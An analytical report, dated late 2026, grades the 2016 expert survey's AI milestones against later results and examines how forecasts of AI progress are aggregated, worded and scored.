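The audit covers 62 selected AI systems. Training compute is public for all 35 systems with downloadable weights, but METR has published a time horizon for none of them. METR has measured 26 of the 27 closed systems, but 19 of the 27 have no estimate of training compute. Only seven systems have both figures, so anyone who fits a line relating compute to time horizon is relying on seven systems whose developers happened to reveal enough.

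Revising a test can also change the measured rate of progress, even when the actual rate stays the same. Costa compared seven models' time horizons on two versions of METR's tasks, using a logarithmic scale. If the new version had lengthened every horizon by the same percentage, the line relating the two would have a slope of 1. The estimated slope was 1.206, so a doubling on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. A horizon that doubled every six months on the old version would double every five months on the new one. With so few models, the true slope could plausibly be anywhere from 1.02 to 1.39.

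The result can also depend on the scale. For six models tested on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, the slope was 0.98 on one scale and 1.98 on another. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion would take about 23 to 31 models tested on both versions. METR's time horizons for March 2025 and November 2026 call for the same caution because they come from different sets of tasks. They have clearly grown a great deal, but the exact rate is less certain.

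METR also supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, or 73%. If its methods are biased, repeating them on more models will not reveal the bias. However, Costa seems to have counted 26 models twice, once for the 50% horizon and once for the 80% horizon. Counting each model once would lower METR's share to 58%. He chose the systems for their usefulness in studying compute and capability, so METR's share of the audit does not represent its share of AI evaluations in general.

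### From individual answers to a group forecast

How researchers combine hundreds of survey answers into a few dates can change whether a forecast looks early or late. For learning Go from about as many games as a human plays, the median answer in 2016 among respondents who named a date was 8.5 years, or the end of 2024. The figure Grace and colleagues published, which pools both ways of asking the question and averages fitted curves, is 17.6 years, or early 2034. If no such program exists today, it is two years overdue by the first figure but not due for another seven years by the second.

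Adamczewski found poor curve fits for more than 15% of individual answers in the 2023 survey, which would matter to anyone grading respondents one by one.

The group's forecast depends on how researchers combine individual answers, because an average can differ greatly from a median. Suppose five people give an event chances of 0%, 0%, 5%, 50% and 95% by some date. The average is 30%, which is not close to anyone's answer. The median is 5%, which is close to three of the answers but doesn't reflect how high the other two are. The real answers were often that divided. Many people put the chance of every occupation being automated by 2100 near 0%, and many others put it near 100%.

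Adamczewski treated the questions about all tasks and all occupations as one and used medians to combine the answers. He got a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. The 50% date falls between the two published ones. He chose the median partly because it gives the same answer whether one combines years or probabilities, but he had very low confidence that it was better than the average.

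Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the earlier date, the one for tasks, and the seventh gave both.

### Forecasting what a panel will say

In one of LEAP's first surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outperforms any human software engineer. The institute asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

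A forecaster's probability of rapid progress can be quite different from the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid". Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance of rapid progress, and thinks that 90% of the panel would recognise it if it happened and 10% would choose "rapid" even if it did not. The expected share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. Another forecaster who sees almost no chance of rapid progress might also answer 26%, because they expect that share of the panel to call moderate progress rapid.

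The best answer also depends on the scoring. The institute penalised squared errors, so the first forecaster should answer 26%. If it had penalised absolute errors, the best answer would have been 10%, the more likely of the two outcomes. Few people work this out during a survey, and at least one respondent later said he had misread the question.

The scenarios were also open to interpretation. Even the slow-progress scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents who expected less progress than that still had to pick one of the three scenarios, while some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow one.

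Nobody can objectively score whether progress was "rapid", so the institute had a good reason to ask experts to forecast a panel's votes, which can be counted. After readers objected, it corrected the wording by early December 2025. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* now describes the 23% as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The error affected one question out of 18, but the one closest to what most readers wanted to know. Asking for both the probability and the expected vote would have avoided the error.

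### Writing a forecast that people can grade

Costa recommends that a dated forecast specify its target, the version of the test, the exact model and tools, and the computing power allowed for each answer. Forecasters should also report how far their evidence depends on one source and fix the scoring method in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute came close to meeting these standards in 2026 with its question about METR's 80% time horizon at the end of the year. The question left open only what happens if METR changes its tasks.

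The table applies the same approach to the school essay, as the organisers might have worded it in 2016 for a forecast about mid-2023.

| Point in dispute | 2016 wording | Version that people could grade |
|---|---|---|
| System | Anything a top lab could build within a year | A single general-purpose system open to the public by 30 June 2023 |
| Task | An essay for a high-school history class | 20 essays on questions drawn at random from one named exam board's 2023 papers, with one attempt each and no human editing |
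| Standard | "High grades" | At least 15 essays earn one of the board's top two grades |
| Judges | Not specified | Three of the board's examiners mark the essays mixed with students' work, without knowing which is which, and the middle mark counts |
| Originality | Passes plagiarism detectors | A named program finds no passage of more than 20 words copied from a published source |
| No attempt | Not specified | The organisers run the test themselves; if they don't, nobody scores the forecast |

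This version would have settled the argument between Levermore and Alexander, because one of them could have looked up the result. But it would have cost money to run, and each respondent would have needed much longer to read their four milestones at this length. It is also narrower, since a system could pass the exam board's test and still write poor essays for a teacher who expects something else. Organisers who want forecasts they can grade will probably have to ask fewer questions and pay for some of the tests themselves.

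## The 2016 milestones after ten years

The 2016 survey's ten-year forecast period ended in mid-2026. The grades below are this report's own and cover all 32 milestones as of December 2026. Other graders would grade some milestones differently.

A task is "met" if a public result satisfies the wording on an ordinary reading. It is "disputed" if a result comes close but fails on one condition, or if nobody has run the comparison that the wording requires. Disputed tasks count as unmet in a strict total and as met in a lenient one. "Not shown" means only that no adequate public result supports a better grade. Labs have little reason to attempt many of these tasks, so some are probably feasible already. The grades for games and robots are the least certain, and may not reflect a demonstration from 2026.

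In the tables, the median date comes from respondents who named dates, and the chance by 2026 comes from those who gave probabilities. AI Impacts published both figures.

### Language and knowledge

| Task | Median date | Chance by 2026 | Grade | Evidence and earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 50% | Met | ChatGPT, 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 50% | Met | ChatGPT, 2022 |
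| Give good answers where no definite answer exists | 2026 | 40% | Met | ChatGPT, 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2023 | 25% | Met | GPT-4, 2023 |
| Translate about as well as an untrained bilingual | 2023 | 50% | Disputed | ChatGPT, 2023; no test against amateurs in most popular languages |
| Translate speech in a new language, learning only from subtitled films | 2026 | 30% | Disputed | Whisper, 2022; it learned from mixed web audio, not only films |
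| Handle phone banking as well as human operators | 2022 | 40% | Not shown | One large bank's voice bot disappointed in 2025 |
| Translate a newly discovered language from one bilingual document | 2036 | 20% | Not shown | Gemini 1.5 came closest in 2024, with much more material |
| Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 2046 | 1% | Not shown | No known case |

The 2023 graders disagreed about the history essay, but there is better evidence than either of them used. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had earned a 5, the top grade, on the Advanced Placement exam in US history. The exam, which American high-school students take for university credit, includes essays, and OpenAI paid qualified people to mark them. The grade also covers multiple-choice questions, but it is hard to see how a model could earn a 5 with poor essays.

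Whisper, OpenAI's speech model, learned to translate many languages into English from web recordings paired with English text. That is close to learning from subtitles, and the survey doesn't specify how good the translation must be. A strict grader would require the model to learn a language withheld from its earlier training, using only subtitled films.

Phone banking is the most likely of the three undemonstrated tasks to be feasible already. The best-known public test went badly, and in August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts it had linked to a new voice bot, after admitting it still needed the staff. But one bank's product from 2025 is weak evidence of what a leading AI company could build by the end of 2026.

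The milestone for a newly discovered language requires a model to translate it as well as a team of experts, using only a single document in both languages. Google gave Gemini 1.5 more than that for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model had a grammar book, a word list and some sample sentences, and it translated about as well as one person who had studied the same material.

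### Code and physical laws

| Task | Median date | Chance by 2026 | Grade | Evidence and earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write readable Python for simple algorithms | 2026 | 50% | Met | Codex, 2021 |
| Learn to sort lists much longer than any in training | 2021 | 50% | Disputed | A learned sorting method, 2020; its designers supplied much of the form |
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 2026 | 20% | Disputed | AI Feynman, 2020; it received measurements instead of exploring |

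Coding agents now write programs far larger than a sorting routine. The only remaining objection to the Python grade is that the agents learned from existing code, which the survey's wording does not clearly rule out.

AI Feynman, a program by two physicists at MIT, recovered all 100 equations in a test set drawn from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. It worked from tables of numbers, and someone had already chosen the relevant variables. The 2016 milestone was a system that spends time in a simulated world, experiments with a ball, and writes down Newton's laws. Choosing what to measure is a large part of that task, so a strict grader should not count the program as meeting the milestone.

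### Mathematics

| Task | Median date | Chance by 2026 | Grade | Evidence and earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam contest | 2051 | 5% | Met | DeepSeekMath-V2, November 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and generate them | 2066 | 5% | Disputed | OpenAI's models, 2026; people supplied most of the problems |

The Putnam is a six-hour contest for undergraduates in North America, with a maximum score of 120. Most entrants solve none of its 12 problems. The Mathematical Association of America, which runs the contest, reports in *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026) that the median score was 2 among the 4,335 students who entered in December 2025. The 2016 respondents who named dates gave AI a 10% chance of matching the best entrants by 2031.

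*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports the earliest result that clearly counts. The model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 118 on the 2024 contest, in which the best student scored 90. It started each problem with 64 attempted proofs, checked each one 64 times, and kept refining the most promising. Human experts then marked the best proofs. But the problems had been public for almost a year, so the model could have seen solutions in training.

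The 2025 contest removes that doubt. The start-up Axiom received the problems from an official proctor as each session began and gave them to its AxiomProver system. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the system solved all 12, writing its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The best student scored 110.

But AxiomProver finished only eight problems within the exam time, which would have earned 80 points if the unfinished ones earned nothing. One of its proofs took 518 minutes, longer than the exam itself. A grader who enforced the time limit would reject this result and perhaps DeepSeek's too, but the survey's wording does not mention time. A specialised system is also no longer necessary. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model, proved ten of the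 same 12 problems when it could use a proof checker. Another team's system built around Claude proved all 12.

The research milestone is harder to grade because it has several conditions. AI must generate theorems good enough for top journals and prove them routinely and without help.

Little doubt remains about quality. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about points in a plane that are exactly one unit apart. OpenAI describes it as a general-purpose model not trained specifically for mathematics. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and one of them would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, among the most selective journals in the field.

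Many more proofs followed the first, which alone would not have shown that AI can prove theorems routinely. In June, Howlett's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026) reported that the best model had solved six or seven of ten research-level problems in a test called First Proof. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems. Finding them took about $2,000 of computing at the company's customer prices.

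The largest release came on 6 October. OpenAI had given its agents about 4,000 problems, and they solved 372, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *New Math from OpenAI* that most solutions came from a single prompt and took an average of three hours' computing. The success rate was 9%, but mathematicians had failed to solve these problems, and a person who solved hundreds of them in a few weeks would count as proving theorems routinely.

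Not all the papers were fit to publish. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Australian Computer Society, 2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible and, as a journal editor, would have thrown it out. OpenAI also withdrew three of the 722 papers, all three from the group without computer-checked proofs. Bad writing is a smaller obstacle than a bad proof, though, because an editor can ask for a rewrite.

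AI still doesn't clearly meet the condition of generating the theorems itself. People chose the 4,000 problems. A system called FAR goes further by finding its own problems in published papers, but it still proves statements that people wrote down. Techno-Science's *This AI combs through thousands of articles* describes a trial of FAR in combinatorics, the mathematics of discrete arrangements. FAR started with 51,110 papers, collected 4,717 open problems and selected 77 results as worth a mathematician's attention. Its developers examined 15 of these and found all of them correct, though one was already known.

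The October result on the Riemann hypothesis may be a better example. It was a proof of a weaker statement, but still a major advance. Choosing which weaker statement to aim for is part of generating theorems. However, Mowshowitz lists this result among the few that took more than one prompt, so people may have steered the model towards it. A strict grader can still judge the milestone unmet, while a lenient one would date it to 2026, about 40 years before the median forecast.

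### Images, sound and video

| Task | Median date | Chance by 2026 | Grade | Evidence and earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | Late 2020 | 50% | Met | Image models, 2021 |
| Show a filmed scene from a very different angle | 2026 | 50% | Met | 3D scene models, 2021 |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise as well as a typical human | 2026 | 65% | Met | Whisper, 2022 |
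| Recognise a new object after one labelled picture | 2024 | 25% | Disputed | GPT-4 with vision, 2023; no controlled test on truly new objects |
| Read text aloud so that experts can't tell it from a voice actor | 2026 | 50% | Disputed | Microsoft's VALL-E 2, 2024; ordinary listeners, not experts |
| Compose and record a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2026 | 27.5% | Disputed | "Rubberz", 2026; it reached No. 58 |
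| Produce a song that passes for a particular artist's | 2026 | 60% | Disputed | Suno, 2025; no direct test |

"Rubberz", by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, is the best evidence on the Top 40 milestone. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot 100 Hit* (2026) reported in August that the song had climbed to No. 58 on the main US singles chart. Treblo, whose software generates songs from prompts, had released a tool for detecting its own output. The tool rated "Rubberz" as very likely made with Treblo, and the company says the tool's false-positive rate is below one in 10,000.

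The rapper first denied using AI. He later acknowledged using it but said it had nothing to do with the recording process, according to Complex's *Fenix Flexin Does U-Turn, Says He Did Use AI*. If he sang the final version himself, the song would not fully count, because the survey requires the system to output the complete audio file.

A strict grader could count the milestone as unmet, since number 58 is outside the Top 40. But the milestone requires only a song "good enough" to reach the Top 40, and chart positions also depend on promotion and on whether a song stays on sale. In 2025 "I Run", a track with a vocal made partly by the AI music service Suno, was close to entering the same chart. The musician Jaime Brooks recounts in *On America's First AI-Generated Chart Hit* how streaming services removed it after the singer Jorja Smith complained that the voice imitated hers. An AI act had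 also topped a chart of country song downloads that year, though that takes far fewer sales.

The complaint about "I Run" is also the closest thing to evidence for the milestone on imitating an artist. Jaime Brooks finds that most female voices from Suno resemble Billie Eilish, Taylor Swift or Rihanna unless the user works to avoid it. Music Times' *How AI-Generated Songs Are Changing the Music Landscape and Challenging Musicians* (2026) cites a survey in which 97% of listeners could not tell AI music from human music. But those listeners were not comparing songs with one artist's work, and a devoted Taylor Swift fan would be much harder to fool. The companies also block requests for named artists, so their systems may be able to do the task easily even though no one has demonstrated it.

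### Games

| Task | Median date | Chance by 2026 | Grade | Evidence and earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 70% | Met | Pluribus, 2019 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2021 | 70% | Disputed | AlphaStar, 2019; above 99.8% of players |
| Beat professional testers on all Atari games | 2026 | 50% | Disputed | Agent57, 2020; 57 games, not all of them |
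| Explain a machine's moves to a layman | 2026 | 30% | Disputed | ChatGPT, 2022; convincing but perhaps untrue |
| Beat novices on half of Atari games after 20 minutes' practice | 2021 | 40% | Not shown | EfficientZero needed two hours, 2021 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 90% | Not shown | No known win |
| Beat the best Go players after a human amount of practice | Late 2024 | 10% | Not shown | AlphaGo Zero needed about 100 times as many games, 2017 |
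| Play a random computer game like a novice after ten minutes | 2026 | 25% | Not shown | SIMA 2 came closest in 2025 |

AlphaStar failed to beat the very best players reliably. It also failed the survey's requirement that the program be "given a video of the screen", because it received lists of units and their properties directly from the game. Neither gap was large in 2019, and a lab that tried could probably have closed both, but DeepMind moved on to other work.

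DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari test set. This falls short of the milestone's literal wording, since there are several hundred Atari games, but the 57 include the ones researchers had found hardest. Agent57 needed enormous amounts of practice, whereas the other Atari milestone allows only 20 minutes of play. EfficientZero, from researchers at Tsinghua University and Berkeley, came closer to that one. It beat the human benchmark on about half of the 26 games in its test after two hours of play. That is six times the limit, but the benchmark comes from a professional tester, and the milestone requires only beating a novice.

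The gap between human and machine practice is much wider in Go. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the game from scratch in 2017, played 4.9 million games against itself before it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. Lee had played about 50,000. Later programs learned more efficiently but still played millions of games. Researchers had little to gain from reducing that number once computers had already beaten every human.

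DeepMind's SIMA 2 can follow instructions in games it did not train on. That is a different skill from learning an unfamiliar game in ten minutes and playing it about as well as a beginner.

### Robots

| Task | Median date | Chance by 2026 | Grade | Evidence and earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the fastest humans in a 5 km city race on two legs | 2026 | 30% | Disputed | Honor's robot, April 2026; a longer race, without elite runners |
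| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a store employee | Late 2021 | 55% | Not shown | Robots fold clothes, but slowly in the best-known demonstrations |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2026 | 57.5% | Not shown | Robots have built only small designs |

In April 2026 a humanoid robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor ran a half-marathon on roads in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to the organisers. It averaged just under 12 minutes for each 5 km, and no human has ever run 5 km in under 12 and a half minutes. The winning robot the previous year took two hours and 40 minutes. The Honor robot would very probably have beaten the fastest humans over 5 km, though a strict grader can object that no such race took place. Strict grading looks more pedantic here than for any of the other disputed milestones.

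Robot hands have improved much less than robot legs. In October 2024 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot that took clothes out of a dryer and folded them, but much more slowly than a person. In 2025 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used two robot arms to build small designs from standard LEGO bricks. To assemble a full LEGO set, a robot would have to follow printed pictures and find each piece in a pile that can contain thousands of parts, many of them tiny.

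### How many the panel expected

These grades give a strict total of 10 milestones and a lenient total of 23. The sum of the experts' probabilities is the number of milestones they expected by 2026.

Of the 28 tasks that people who named dates had put at even odds or better, nine had also passed their 90% date by mid-2026, and the other 19 were somewhere between 50% and 90%. Of the remaining four, three had just reached 10%, and the Putnam contest had not reached even that. Rounding each forecast as Levermore did, with a minimum of 10%, gives:

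9 × 0.9 + 19 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.1 = 18.0

Linear interpolation between the dates gives 18.4, so rounding makes little difference this time. The respondents who gave probabilities expected far fewer milestones, and their median answers for ten years add up to 12.9. Adding medians only approximates what an average respondent expected, but it is close enough to show the gap.

| | Milestones by 2026 |
|---|---|
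| Expected by people who named dates | 18.0 |
| Expected by people who gave probabilities | 12.9 |
| Met, strict grading | 10 |
| Met, lenient grading | 23 |

Both groups overestimated progress if the tasks are graded strictly and underestimated it if they are graded leniently. If a grader accepted half of the disputed tasks, the total would be between 16 and 17. Progress would then look slower than the named dates implied but faster than the probabilities implied.

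The total also depends on chance. If the 32 outcomes were independent, it would usually fall within about five of the expected number. The strict total of ten would then be consistent with an expected total of 12.9 but not 18, while the lenient total of 23 would be too high for 12.9 and barely consistent with 18. The outcomes are far from independent, so the true margins are wider. A count of milestones therefore can't be used to tell whether the experts were too bold or too cautious.

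### Why the Brier score is little help

The Brier score is much less informative about the named dates now than it was in early 2023. Rounding leaves 19 of the 32 forecasts at exactly 50%, and each of those adds 0.25 to the total squared error whether or not AI managed the task, so only the other 13 can affect the comparison between graders.

| Brier score (lower is better) | Named dates | Gave probabilities |
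|---|---|---|
| Strict grading | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Lenient grading | 0.30 | 0.33 |

Counting 23 milestones as met instead of ten improves the score for the named dates by only about 0.03. The result depends much more on four tasks that this group gave a 90% chance and that nobody is known to have done: phone banking, laundry, Angry Birds and the 20-minute Atari test. Each adds 0.81 to the total squared error when counted as a failure and would add 0.01 as a success. If all four are in fact feasible, the lenient score falls from 0.30 to 0.20, which takes it from worse than always saying 50% to clearly better without any new achievement by AI.

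The experts who gave probabilities gave them for a ten-year horizon, so their forecasts need no rounding. Which group of experts did better depends on the grading. The more cautious answers score much better if the disputed tasks don't count, and slightly worse if they do.

### Early and late

Dates are more informative than a yes or no because they show how far off each forecast was. The next table compares the earliest date for each task with the median date from people who named a date.

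| Compared with the median date | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| More than a year early | 6 | 13 |
| Within a year | 4 | 10 |
| Still not met more than a year after it | 9 | 5 |
| Not met, median in mid-2026 | 10 | 2 |
| Not met, median in 2036 or later | 3 | 2 |

The ten cases under strict grading with a median in mid-2026 cannot yet be counted as late, because under the survey's definition a demonstration as late as mid-2027 could still make the forecast correct. That leaves six early and nine late milestones under strict grading, and 13 early and five late under lenient grading.

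Under either grading, AI first met each task before its median date or within a year after it, or has not met it at all. If progress had been slower than forecast across the board, one would expect some tasks to have arrived two or three years late. The unmet tasks look more like ones that researchers abandoned or, in the case of laundry, a skill that remains hard.

The experts were also too sure about the tasks they considered easiest. They gave nine tasks a 90% chance of being achieved by dates that had passed by mid-2026. If the forecasts were well calibrated, about one of the nine should have missed its date. Four did under lenient grading and six under strict grading. In 2023, too few of these dates had passed for anyone to notice the overconfidence.

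### The pattern by field

The grades are less ambiguous when one separates the fields.

| Field | Tasks | Expected, named dates | Expected, probabilities | Met, strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge | 9 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 4 to 6 |
| Code and physical laws | 3 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1 to 3 |
| Mathematics | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 to 2 |
| Images, sound and video | 7 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3 to 7 |
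| Games | 8 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 1 to 4 |
| Robots | 3 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0 to 1 |

Mathematics is the only field where AI did better than both groups expected under either grading. Robotics is the only field where it did worse under either grading, though it had only three tasks and the race result is recent. In games, AI did worse than the named dates implied, even if every disputed game counts. The other fields are roughly on schedule or ahead, depending on the grader. Levermore saw much the same pattern in 2023, but mathematics was then among the tasks AI had not touched, and it is now the field where the forecasts were furthest off.

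The forecasts for the two mathematics milestones were wrong in different ways. Respondents who named dates were very unsure when AI would prove research theorems, giving it a 10% chance by 2026, 50% by 2066 and 90% by 2106, so they thought success in 2026 was possible but unlikely. They were more confident that AI would take a long time to match the best students on the Putnam, but it did so more than five years before the date by which they gave it a 10% chance. They also expected AI to reach the Putnam milestone 15 years before it could prove research theorems, but the two results came within about a year of each other.

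The largest error in the other direction is for Angry Birds, which is more than six years past its median date. The 20-minute Atari test and laundry are each at least five years past theirs. These delays are still growing, so the final errors are unknown. Errors for milestones that arrived early could also be larger, since a task that experts expected in five years can't arrive 40 years early.

The experts may have simply extended whatever was working in 2016, which would explain much of this pattern. AlphaGo had just won, Atari programs were improving every few months, and four of the nine tasks the experts gave a 90% chance of being done by 2026 were games. No system at the time could do contest mathematics, and they put both mathematics tasks decades away. They could not have known that training on text would produce systems that could do mathematics, or that the leading labs would largely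 stop competing at games.

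## What past accuracy says about later forecasts

There is only weak evidence that any one group has forecast AI clearly better than the others, or that people who were right about past questions tend to be right about later ones. The record is therefore a poor basis for choosing whose forecasts to trust. Readers can also correct a set of forecasts for its errors so far, whoever made them, but the usual corrections go wrong when the set is small, unfinished or full of closely related events.

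### Experts, superforecasters and simple rules

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives the fairest comparison because everyone answered the same questions under the same rules. Of its 172 questions, 38 have known answers, on topics ranging from nuclear weapons and renewable energy to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate on these. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Participants did much better than a sample of the educated public, whose score would have been near the tournament's 3rd percentile.

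The experts and superforecasters tied overall, but a list with more AI questions would probably have put the experts ahead. On the four questions about AI capabilities, the experts had given the actual results a much higher probability than the superforecasters had. The superforecasters came closer on hydrogen prices and carbon capture.

Individual participants in both groups failed to beat two rules that need no judgement, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. AI benchmark scores, however, change quickly. In mid-2022, just after Minerva had raised the MATH record to 50.3%, the no-change rule would have given 50.3% for 2024. The experts' median forecast of 80% was also too low, but much closer.

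Pooling the forecasts improved accuracy more than expertise did. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, because people's separate mistakes partly cancel out. But the median did not beat trend extrapolation, and there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule. Pooling cannot remove a mistake that nearly everyone shares, such as underestimating how fast AI test scores will rise.

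Simple rules are hard to beat in other subjects too. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat basic statistical models by only 3% on sports results and 6% on film takings. Alexander, who writes the blog, argues that such percentages can hide a real improvement. Adding the teams' past results to a model based only on which team was at home improved the sports forecasts by 0.8 percentage points, and the market improved them by another 0.4, half as much. Leagues also work to keep matches uncertain, so sport may be an unusually hard test.

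Metaculus, which gives more weight to forecasters with good track records, beat a simple formula, but by less on AI questions than on questions overall.

### Extending a trend

Trend extrapolation held its own against a crowd of forecasters, and the AI Futures Project guessed in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that it has a better record than intuition alone. Its examples include early forecasts of human-level AI based on computing power. In about 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the researcher Shane Legg each predicted human-level AI in the late 2020s. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that it would arrive in 2010, then moved the date to 2040 in 1999.

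The AI Futures Project thinks these forecasts compare well with what most people would have said at the time. But Moravec's first date failed, and the other dates have not yet arrived. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, the programmer Dan Luu recalls checking predictions by futurists, including Kurzweil, in 2022 and finding them generally wrong in both their results and their reasoning. Both judgements could be right, since someone can extend one trend correctly and still be wrong about most of its consequences.

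Extrapolation also leaves much to judgement. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues described a simple way to estimate when AI could replace a leading company's programmers. They take the factor by which AI speeds up the programmers' work, subtract 1 so that the result is zero if AI has no effect, and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo, one of the three authors, estimated that AI currently made programmers twice as fast, that the remainder doubled every five months and that replacement would require a 20-fold speed-up. The remainder must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing just one of these estimates gives a quite different date.

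| Current speed-up | Doubling time | Date of 20-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 times | 3.6 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest | November 2027 |
| 1.2 times, the top of METR's measured range | 5 months | May 2029 |

All three rows extend the same kind of trend from the same month, but their dates span a year and a half. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in how fast exponential growth accelerates can greatly change when an event happens.

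Adjusting a model's forecast by intuition can help, but it is hard to know when it will. In April 2025 Lifland's model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, and he moved his forecast to 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model. Later that year he thought events had supported the adjustment. By November 2026 Lifland and colleagues expected AI that can replace the best human researchers, a harder target, to arrive in 2027. If they are right, the model's date was already too late and the adjustment made the forecast less accurate.

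### The record of company leaders

Todd ranked groups of forecasters by how well they predicted AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were mostly the only group that was too optimistic, and in his view only slightly. He thinks someone who read a company leader's "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

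That error is small in months but large relative to the forecast. Something promised in six months that arrives in 18 takes three times as long as forecast. By the same factor, something forecast to take five years would take 15, so Todd's rule is no reason to accept company leaders' longer-range dates.

Company leaders know about unreleased models, which should help them forecast the next few months, but they also benefit from optimism about AI. In *Promises are cheap*, Marcus complains that news organisations repeat predictions from people who stand to profit, without mentioning their interests or their past mistakes. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction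 rampage*, Marcus (2026) regards this as the old forecast with a later date. The two claims differ, but someone who keeps predicting an event for the end of next year will probably be right eventually, which would be poor evidence of skill.

The choice of predictions to grade matters as much as the forecasters' interests. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives company leaders a much worse record than Todd does. By early September the website had settled five of its 11 forecasts, and only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal had come true. Heads of AI companies made three of the four failed predictions, and Hinton made the fourth, about radiologists. But the site collects the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be unusually bold. It also grades them as hits or misses, whereas Todd allows a delay of up to a year.

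Anyone can also pick out a bad prediction by a sceptic. Luu's main subject is Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of AI companies, who said in November 2024 that Meta was "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025, to $201 billion. One bad prediction does not show how accurate Zitron has been overall, just as one of Musk's does not show how accurate company leaders have been.

Todd's ranking also covers only one period, in which progress sped up. People who expected the fastest progress were likely to look best, whether they had good reasons or were always optimistic. To tell the two groups apart, we would need to see who notices a slowdown.

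### From short-run accuracy to long-run views

The organisers of the 2022 tournament also wanted to know whether they could use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust. They divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The more accurate participants did not consistently give higher or lower estimates, and every correlation between accuracy and estimated risk was close to zero.

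This does not prove that short-run skill is useless for longer forecasts. Luck affects anyone's score on 38 questions, and only a few of these were about AI, so a real link could be hard to detect. The long-run questions were also about disasters by the end of the century. Someone's accuracy in forecasting AI benchmarks may be little help in judging their views on such disasters but still be some help in judging their benchmark forecasts for next year.

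In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put the chance at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs most. These questions are a better test than a general accuracy score, because people say in advance which events should change their minds.

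Epoch AI found that respondents to the AI Digest survey who expected human-level AI sooner also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. High scores therefore give some support to those who expect it early, but can't show that the remaining steps to human-level AI will be equally quick.

Older predictions of human-level AI give little reason to trust experts on distant dates. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions made since 1950. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. The experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, and recent predictions looked much like old ones that had already failed. Most of these forecasters had never had their earlier forecasts graded, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

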